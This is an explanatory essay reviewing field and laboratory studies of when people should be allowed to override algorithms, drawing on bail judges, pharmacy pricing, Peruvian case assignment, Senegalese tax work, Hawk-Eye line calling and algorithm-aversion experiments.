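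The average loss of 5.77 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of products. If new parts brought in a tenth of profits, overrides would have added about 2.3 per cent to total profit through new parts and taken away about 8 per cent through all the others. A retailer with that mix would earn most by accepting its buyers' overrides on new parts alone. If a retailer sold mainly new products, its buyers might outperform the tool overall.

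The experiment measured the value of the buyers' overrides, given how much the buyers knew. It did not test whether they would stop calling their suppliers if they could no longer overrule the tool, which is the loss of effort that Athey and colleagues worry about. Testing that requires taking away people's discretion, as one experiment did with managers in Peru.

Local knowledge did not help everywhere. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) studies a Chinese pharmacy chain whose headquarters set prices with quantitative tools based on past sales. In September 2018 the chain let the managers of ten stores choose their own prices, within limits, for 48 non-prescription drugs. The managers met customers every day and knew their nearby competitors. They also earned a commission on their store's revenue, which gave them an incentive to use what they knew, so α in Aghion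 and Tirole's model was probably close to 1.

They changed little for two months. In November and December they raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by an average of 5.7 per cent, relative to similar drugs that headquarters still priced in the same stores, and the number sold fell by 7.5 per cent. The study also reports that revenue from these drugs fell by 28.7 per cent. The changes in price and sales would reduce revenue by only about 2 per cent, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

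The managers seem to have underestimated how many customers they would lose by raising prices, because they had to guess that number but could read the higher margin straight off the new price. Gies College of Business (2024) reports this as the researchers' explanation. In their laboratory test of it, participants who had to click to see information about competition and demand raised prices more than those who had it in front of them. In the field, the losses came from managers with less than 80 months at the chain and from stores with few competitors nearby. More experienced managers made no significant change to prices and neither lost nor gained significant revenue, so their local knowledge may have been worth very little for this decision.

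The car-parts buyers had information that the tool lacked. The pharmacy managers had some too, but they also had to work out how demand would respond to a price, the sort of calculation headquarters' tools were meant to do. Research at another large retailer, summarised in *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, fits this pattern. Managers there improved on a forecasting model when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when under pressure from colleagues or when they had the wrong incentives.

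### Judges

Averages can hide differences between people as well as between products. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later published in the Review of Economic Studies, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured overrides by 62 bail judges in a large city on the American east coast, using data on 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

Bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. In one jurisdiction, the law told judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

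These overrides are hard to check because a person in jail can't miss a court date. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved or whether the override was right. Researchers can't just drop these cases, because the defendants judges release probably differ from those they detain. From the data alone, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98 per cent.

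Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range in three steps.

1. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants is set against an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Otherwise a lenient judge would look like a bad forecaster merely because she releases more people.
2. They estimated how often everyone in that low-scoring group would misbehave, including those in jail. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of people. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of the group see misconduct among 12 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 14 per cent for the whole group.
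3. They repeated this for other cut-off scores, to cover the range of the judges' release rates, and corrected for the luck in each judge's record.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than random release at the same rate.

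A judge can do worse than a lottery without meaning to, if the people she detains are, on average, safer than the people she releases. Among released defendants, 15.9 per cent misbehaved, while an estimated 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. Since 83 per cent went free, these figures imply a rate of only about 9 per cent among those who stayed in jail. That figure is rough, because the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and a one-point change in it moves the 9 per cent by about six points.

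Some of this damage came from money bail. The study counts defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail the judge set, even if the judge expected them to pay. Judges who did worse than the algorithm used money bail more often, and their results were particularly poor when they did. They may have misjudged what defendants could afford as well as their risk. A judge might also detain someone out of fear of blame, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. But the results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only new arrests, only arrests for violent offences, or the estimated social cost of each offence.

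### What distinguishes the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. Experience, sex, race, politics and a law degree did not predict who would do well. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

To find out why some judges did better than others, Angelova and colleagues modelled how each group usually decided, using only the facts that the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost equally, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own habits, while the other judges did worse than theirs. So the two groups treated the shared facts similarly but differed in how they used the rest of the file.

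For example, the weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicts misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a note that the defendant posed a threat to others, even though such a note does predict misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision.

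The weaker judges also reacted to things that had nothing to do with the case. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Individual judges' records are too noisy to identify the better judges reliably and give only them the final word. A judge's record in the first half of her cases does predict her record in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as "better" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so their better group probably includes some who did worse. The algorithm was also a simple points system. When the judges were compared with a modern machine-learning model trained on the same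 facts, the share who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

### A randomised trial with a different answer

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the county. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored each defendant based on age and criminal record, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. The researchers decided at random whether the judge saw the recommendation.

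When a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendations, the judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often but made no fewer mistakes. The judge's overrides weren't clearly good decisions either. The tool never decided alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how it would have performed. Across that range, it would have demanded cash bail from substantially more people who would not have been arrested again than the judge did. If an unnecessary demand for bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest, the judge did better than the tool. At lower weights, it is unclear which did better. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

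Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test whether judges or the algorithm are better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead evaluate the tool as the county had set it up, including its risk threshold. A tool can rank people well and still make bad decisions because its threshold is too low. In that case the county could give the judge the final word, but it could also change the threshold, a change to the system that would affect every later case.

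The trial's results are also interim, covering about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, and they come from a different place and a different tool. Even in the east-coast city, a few judges beat the algorithm, so a good result for human judgement in one courtroom isn't very surprising.

### Pooled experiments from 2020 to 2023

Most experiments on this question take place in laboratories or online, where researchers know the right answer to every case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combined systems.

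People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' *g*, the standardised difference between two average scores). But they did worse than whichever was better by itself, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first comparison matters to an organisation that has to keep a person in charge, while the second is more relevant to one that is free to choose. The second is a strict test, because the better of two measured scores is partly due to luck.

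The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people working alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

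Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one would have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If so, giving people the final word helps most on tasks they already do well without the algorithm.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used systems that sort cases into categories rather than language models. They also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first circulated in December 2025. Typically, a participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out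 which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on results.

The combination of person and AI did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone when people got feedback (0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people can only learn to tell right answers from wrong ones if they see the outcome.

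The evidence for this is limited. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Papers with feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways. Still, this is consistent with the pharmacy findings. Experienced managers avoided the costly price rises, and repeated decisions with feedback reduced the bias in a follow-up laboratory experiment.

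Outside the laboratory, whether people find out that they were wrong to overrule an algorithm depends on the kind of decision. A judge who releases a man against the algorithm's advice will hear about it if he is arrested again. If she detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, she will never find out whether he would have come to court, so she can keep detaining people unnecessarily for her whole career. The buyer in the car-parts shop, by contrast, can see whether a part she insisted on keeping sells.

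### Newer models

A larger review covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and the agents will keep adding new studies. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

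This looks worse than the earlier 0.23, but the two confidence intervals overlap too much to show a real decline. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain. They accept only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in the sample must be a year or more behind those in use.

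*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which doctors worked on diagnoses with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that did much better than they did.

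The other test involved forecasting which business ventures would do well. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best forecaster was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining its predictions with those of the best human expert gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, no better than Gemini achieved alone. No other pairing of a person and a model beat Gemini alone either. This suggests that the experts knew little of value that the model had missed, or that simple combination couldn't extract it. Because the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, the test doesn't show what an expert would have done with a veto.

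Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger models. Where those models make fewer errors, a person has to be more selective about overruling them, as the buyer does when her software's errors fall from 15 to five. But an expert who could once have found the remaining errors may also stop looking for them, which Campagner and colleagues call the "dominance trap". In seven sets of clinical data, they found that a large advantage for the AI could keep doctors and the AI together from doing better than the AI alone, because doctors corrected it less.

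They also found that doctors and AI together could still perform best when doctors accepted the AI's answers too readily, as long as the two tended to make different mistakes. A buyer who learned what sells from the same records as the software will probably miss the same parts, so her approval adds little. A mechanic can help her more by telling her about his vans, because that information comes from outside those records.

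## What changes when the algorithm overrules or replaces the person?

If the shop takes away the buyer's veto, it loses her good overrides along with her bad ones. She may also put in less effort, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. A milder option is to let her decide first and have the software reverse decisions that differ from its own. There are field studies of both arrangements, mostly in public agencies and on tennis courts.

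### Handing out cases in Peru

At OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, legal analysts draft the charges against a company, assess its reply and prepare the final decision. A case expires if the agency doesn't decide it within nine months of notifying the company, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders traditionally assigned cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, so it hired dozens of temporary analysts and built an algorithm to assign the cases.

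Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested the algorithm in a randomised experiment. The algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The experimenters erased the lists of a randomly chosen group of analysts, and managers divided those cases within the group as they saw fit. In the final sample of 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, managers assigned 572 cases to 39 analysts and the algorithm assigned 833 to the other 56.

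The algorithm worked in four steps.

1. It grouped the cases by economic sector and urgency, shuffled each group, and dealt the cases out evenly among the sector's analysts.
2. From each analyst's pile, it picked the cases with the highest total value that the analyst had time to finish.
3. It put those cases in a schedule, with start and end dates for each legal stage.
4. It did all this for 100 different shuffles, and the agency used the one with the most cases due to finish by 31 December 2023.

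The second step is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem. Suppose an analyst has 20 working days. An urgent case takes 12 days and is worth 5 points, and two ordinary cases take 10 days each and are worth 3 points each. The urgent case doesn't leave enough time for either ordinary one, so her best choice is the two ordinary cases, for 6 points.

The algorithm therefore optimised which cases each analyst worked on and in what order, but it left the match between cases and people mostly to chance. It allowed time for each case based on the case's sector and complexity, regardless of who handled it. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the algorithm.

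Ferreira and Cermeño León had predicted that the algorithm would get more cases finished on time. Instead, it lowered the share by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 42 of the 833 cases. About 40 per cent of all cases finished by the end of December. (The paper calls this the rate for the managers' group, but its own tables give 44 per cent for that group and 38 per cent for the algorithm's.)

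The evidence for a loss is moderately strong. The estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points. Without adjustments for the mix of cases and analysts, the estimate is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the labels "manager" and "algorithm" among the analysts 1,000 times, about 7 per cent of the reshuffles gave an effect at least as large. The agency also cancelled seven of the 46 lists in the managers' group before the work began, but only two of the 58 in the algorithm's group.

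The experiment also tested a gentler kind of automation, in which the analyst's spreadsheet showed the algorithm's suggested completion dates for some randomly chosen cases. Analysts didn't have to follow these dates, but showing them raised timely completion by about 4 points. The gain seems to have come mostly from cases that managers had assigned. Among cases on the same analyst's list, a suggested date added 5.3 points when managers had assigned the cases and 0.5 when the algorithm had, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Some analysts may have moved dated cases forward and left undated ones for later, in which case the agency gained less than 4 points overall.

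Neither kind of automation had a detectable effect on fines or appeals. The result for appeals is fairly informative, because companies appealed in 31 per cent of cases and the estimated effect of the algorithm was almost exactly zero. The result for fines is much less informative, because it rests on 396 cases and is compatible with fines anywhere from a quarter lower to a half higher.

### Why the managers did better

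In the group where managers assigned cases, an analyst with above-average experience was 15 points more likely to get a complex case than a less experienced colleague. In the algorithm's group, the gap was 3 points, about what random assignment would produce. The loss from the algorithm was roughly 9 or 10 points in complex cases and less than 1 point in simple ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. In another version of the analysis, the difference between complex and simple cases is smaller and not statistically significant. Ferreira and Cermeño León also don't directly show that experienced analysts finish complex cases faster than other analysts do.

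If they are right, it is still unclear how much of the managers' advantage came from private information. The managers knew from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, and the agency had no data on either. But its records included the experience of the analysts it already employed, and a rule that sent complex cases to analysts with more than five years' experience would have taken little programming. So some of the loss may have come from poor design, and a better algorithm might have avoided that part without returning any authority to the managers.

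Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test an algorithm whose assignments managers could override. That arrangement might have kept the schedule and let managers move the hardest cases, or managers might have made so many changes that the algorithm no longer mattered. The experiment may also slightly overstate how well managers assign work, because they had only 39 analysts to consider and could give each one more attention than if they had been assigning work to everyone.

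It also provides little evidence about effort. The managers who lost their discretion had no other task in the experiment on which they could have worked less hard, and the analysts had never chosen their own cases.

### The same tasks from a person or a machine

Workers may find automatic assignment fairer, but in Peru this didn't help. The algorithm did no better in teams where managers spread cases unevenly, even though equal lists should have been most welcome there. Teams with more uneven caseloads finished more cases on time, perhaps because their managers gave more work to faster people.

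An experiment in a warehouse run by the Chinese retailer Alibaba had a very different result. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied workers who collect goods from the shelves. Half got their lists of goods from a machine, and the other half from a person who, according to Olin Blog, was secretly following the same algorithm. Those who got their lists from the machine thought the assignment fairer and were 15.56 to 17.86 per cent more efficient, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

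The same algorithm produced both sets of lists, so better assignments can't explain this gain. Bai and colleagues attribute it to how the workers saw the assignments, since they may suspect a supervisor, but not a machine, of having favourites. In Peru, both groups of analysts received their lists in the usual spreadsheets, so they had less reason to notice who had made them.

The work also differed. Lists of goods are much alike, so it matters little who gets which, and a firm loses almost nothing by ignoring what the supervisor knows. But a legal case can be far too hard for one analyst and routine for another. Automatic assignment should therefore work best where tasks are interchangeable and workers distrust whoever hands out the work.

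### Two tax experiments in Senegal

Senegal's tax administration has tried replacing its officials' judgement in two different tasks, with opposite results.

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) studied company tax audits. Inspectors selected half of a year's audits, and an algorithm that scored companies by risk selected the other half. The study found that the algorithm's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion than the inspectors' and cost more relative to the evasion they detected. Taking the choice away from inspectors did not reduce corruption either.

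The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate has changed a great deal between versions. An earlier version of the abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 per cent. According to another abstract, on a page for a talk by Brockmeyer, both kinds of audit detected similar amounts of evasion, and the algorithm's were quicker and needed fewer staff. In every version, the algorithm's audits were less likely to take place, by 17 percentage points in the latest one. The algorithm had the final word on which companies were on its list, but officials still had to do the audits and left more of its choices undone, so they apparently kept some real authority that the new procedure had not given them.

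The second task was valuing buildings for property tax in the capital, Dakar. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties into two groups. In one group, officials visited each property and judged its value. In the other, an algorithm calculated the value from satellite images and features that officials recorded when they visited. The researchers compared the results with valuations of 2,289 properties by certified assessors, who are too expensive to send everywhere.

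Measured against the assessors' values, the algorithm's average error was 45 per cent smaller than the officials'. A second algorithm, which used only data collected remotely, reduced the error by 56 per cent. It did better because the first algorithm relied on features entered by officials, some of which were wrong. The officials therefore made the decision worse even though they only supplied information.

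The officials undervalued expensive properties in particular, and the richest fifth of properties ended up with a lower effective tax rate than the poorest fifth. The officials probably didn't know what expensive houses were worth. Bribery is a less likely explanation, because they made the same error when Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs of properties in a test where nobody could gain from a low figure. But they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth.

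Two differences help explain why the property algorithm did better than officials while the audit formula did worse than inspectors. The designers of the property algorithm could calibrate it with 4,916 valuations by assessors, whereas nobody had a comparable record of how much tax each company was evading, so the audit formula had to rely on general signs of risk. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled, while the officials in Dakar were guessing at prices that are rarely recorded. The comparison favoured the property algorithm, because it was tested against the same kind of valuation it was built from. But Knebelmann and colleagues also built versions from the property values that residents gave in surveys, and these still did better than the officials.

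The algorithm in Peru resembles the audit formula more than the property one. It had no data on what made a good match between an analyst and a case, and it replaced people who knew something about this.

### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. An official still called the ball in or out, but if a player objected, a camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructed where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the official's call.

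Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used Hawk-Eye review in tennis to study how people decide when a machine may overrule them. Hawk-Eye was already recording ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure officials' mistakes with and without review. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it. They worked out the original calls from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have called it in.

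The study treats Hawk-Eye's measurements, which have an average error of 3.6 mm, as the truth. This is a rare case in which a person who disagrees with the algorithm is almost always wrong, because an umpire has no private information about where a ball landed.

| Mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Ball called in but was out | Ball called out but was in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
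| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, first call | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Final decisions improved a lot, mostly because of the corrections. If officials had grown careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes, their first calls should have become worse, but the table shows a small improvement. After adjusting for the difficulty of the calls and the type of match, Almog and colleagues estimate that the first-call mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8 per cent. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reported the 8 per cent fall as a real gain in accuracy, but it is not statistically significant in the November 2026 version of the study. The study therefore shows more clearly that officials' effort did not collapse than that their first calls improved.

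Officials had good reasons to keep trying. A reversal appeared on a big screen in front of the players and the crowd. Hawk-Eye also checked only the calls that players challenged and corrected just over a quarter of the mistakes, so most first calls stood, right or wrong. In Athey and colleagues' terms, the officials still had the final word most of the time.

The kind of mistake officials made changed most, as they began calling more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

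Almog and colleagues explain this by what happens after a reversal. If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the player who hit it normally loses the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to resolve because it has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire must then judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed, probably with one of the players arguing. Officials who want to avoid such disputes should therefore tend to call "in" when they aren't sure.

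Officials shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which were less painful to put right than wrong "out" calls, even though Hawk-Eye corrected 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls and only 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls. They were therefore not simply trying to avoid being overruled. Their behaviour within matches fits this too, as they tended to avoid repeating the same mistake after a reversal and reacted more strongly when the reversed call had been "out".

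The shift made officials less accurate on the closest serves. Their mistakes on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32 per cent. On other shots, mistakes within 100 mm of the line fell by 2.3 percentage points. Kellogg Insight gives a possible reason. Officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, so they were probably already concentrating as hard as they could. Extra care could help them with slower shots during a rally, but they had little room to improve on a 150 km/h serve, and only their preference for calling "in" changed.

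The study's main weakness is that tournaments did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. They cite two 2026 studies of Major League Baseball's new challenge system for balls and strikes, which likewise found that umpires adjust their close calls in response to challenges.

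An organisation that plans to let an algorithm overrule its staff can't assume that they will keep making the same mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officials' reaction increased Hawk-Eye's value. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, their reaction reduced it. Such a ratio is hard to believe in tennis but plausible in medicine, where missing a disease can be far worse than a false alarm. Almog suggests in Kellogg Insight that bail judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could send those they released back to jail. That rule would then make the judges harsher even in cases where the algorithm doesn't intervene.

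### Wimbledon without line judges

In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an automatic version of Hawk-Eye. The system now calls every ball, and players can no longer challenge the calls. A chair umpire still runs the match and may rule on a ball if the system fails.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal on Wimbledon's Centre Court when Kartal hit a ball well past the baseline. The electronic line-calling system didn't call it out. Somebody had switched the system off by accident, and it had been off for three points before anyone noticed, according to AP's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025). The umpire, Nico Helwerth, had the point replayed. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

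Helwerth had the formal authority to call the ball out. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said he had ruled on the previous two points himself and could have done so again, but she assumed he hadn't seen this ball properly. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he thought it was out. Under the old system, up to nine line umpires each watched particular lines, and a chair umpire who expects a machine to make the calls has less reason to watch all of them. Helwerth also had no video to consult, although people at home could see the replay.

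The failure was hard to notice because the system is silent when a ball lands in, so silence after a close ball could mean either that the ball was in or that the system was off. The problem became clear only when a shot was obviously out. AP reports that two other officials should have told Helwerth that the system was down, but neither did. The tournament also had 50 operators monitoring 144 screens in a control room, according to BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025).

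An organisation that removes people from a decision therefore needs an alarm that goes off when the algorithm stops working, and someone whose job is to pass the alarm on. The person who takes over needs to have seen enough to decide, or to have a recording to look at. Helwerth had the right to decide, but received no alarm, had not seen enough and had no recording to look at.

Wimbledon's first remedy was to stop operators from switching the ball tracking off by hand. That prevents a repeat of this accident, but not other failures. For 2026 the club also added video review on six courts (AP, *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament*, 2026). Players can use it to question an umpire's decision, such as whether a ball bounced twice. It is separate from the line-calling system, so it does not restore their right to challenge line calls.

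In June 2026 the line-calling system broke down during the qualifying tournament, and this time everyone knew. Reuters' *Line calling system glitch halts play at Wimbledon qualifying* reports that play stopped on all courts. Sixteen matches were held up for just over an hour, according to Bluewin's *Les matches des qualifs interrompus par une panne insolite*. Stopping was safe because a tennis match can wait. A hospital that relied on an algorithm to decide which emergency patients to see first would need staff who had practised taking over and could do it at once.

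## Does keeping the final word make people more willing to use an algorithm?

An accurate algorithm doesn't help an organisation if staff ignore it. In Senegal, tax officials had no say in which companies an algorithm chose for audit, and they left many of those audits undone. An organisation might therefore let staff overrule an algorithm, even if this makes decisions worse, because they might not use it otherwise.

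Whether this works depends on why people resist. The buyer in the car-parts shop may think the software is bad at choosing parts. Or she may want to choose the stock herself, and would be just as unhappy to leave the choice to a colleague. Good evidence of the software's accuracy might persuade her if she distrusts it, but it won't do much if she wants to decide for herself. The mechanic has no decision to give up, but he may shop elsewhere if he feels that nobody at the shop gave his vans any thought.

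### Small adjustments to a forecast

People often turn against an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which most participants who knew nothing about an algorithm's record chose its forecasts over human ones. Participants who had seen it make errors were much more likely to choose the human forecasts, even if they had also seen the human do worse. One explanation is that people expect an algorithm to go on making errors but think a person could get everything right. If so, they might accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it.

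Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in a university laboratory, where 288 participants estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, so they had no information that the model lacked. The researchers told everyone that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid up to $5 for accuracy.

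Most participants had to choose in advance between their own forecasts and the model's. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts with their own.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When participants couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them within a limit of either 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result even if it wasn't enough to correct the errors.

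In both experiments, people chose before they had used the model. A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether participants would keep using it after seeing their results. Everyone first used the model for ten forecasts, some with the right to adjust it and some without, and then learned how large the errors had been. For the next ten forecasts, more than 80 per cent of each group chose to use the model in some way. Those who had been able to adjust it were more satisfied with the process, and 30 per cent of them chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

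Some people may therefore give up control more easily after they have had a little of it. But the people without the right to adjust had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had received no feedback on how badly they might do. This could also explain why fewer of them chose the model alone.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
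| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted without limit | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Limited adjustments did not measurably reduce accuracy, while unlimited ones reduced it by about 2 percentiles. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose their own method from the options they had.

Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their main result with a different forecasting task, but they tested only students and online workers, and they say a test with professional forecasters would be especially informative. A tight limit could also do harm where people know something the algorithm doesn't, as the car-parts buyers did about new products.

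### The wish to decide for oneself

In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's, and told them that the average error was the same. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose the other person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. The gains were similar, so people apparently like to influence the result whether the forecasts come from a machine or a person.

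A direct comparison of delegating to AI and to people supports this. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, and asked each participant about delegating to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents did better than they would. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, which suggests that distrust of AI was not the main obstacle.

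It is hard to measure how much people value control, because someone who keeps a decision may simply overrate her own ability. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) varies how much participants gain or lose by giving up control. Suppose a participant is right 60 times in 100, the algorithm is right 80 times, and each correct answer earns £1. Handing over a decision then earns her an extra 20p on average. If she will hand it over only when offered another 30p on top, she is behaving as if keeping the decision were worth 50p.

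Part of that 50p may reflect a mistaken belief about the algorithm, which accurate information should correct. In the 2024 experiment, telling people how the algorithm performed made them more willing to rely on it when ceding control was the more expensive option. They still used it too little, which could be because they wanted to decide for themselves or because they were overconfident.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separated the value of control from such beliefs, in an experiment without algorithms. Participants stated the least favourable terms on which they would let another person decide. They later put a price on the gambles implied by these choices, with no decision right attached. Most priced the gamble from delegating higher than the gamble from deciding themselves, so they had been willing to accept a worse gamble to keep the decision.

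People also give up some decisions more readily than others. In *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found that people were more willing to give up a choice when they were less sure what they would choose, apparently because this spared them from deciding. By the same logic, a new buyer might be glad to leave window regulators to the software, while one who has dealt with the garage for years would object. A firm would then meet the most resistance from staff with strong opinions, whether or not those opinions are right.

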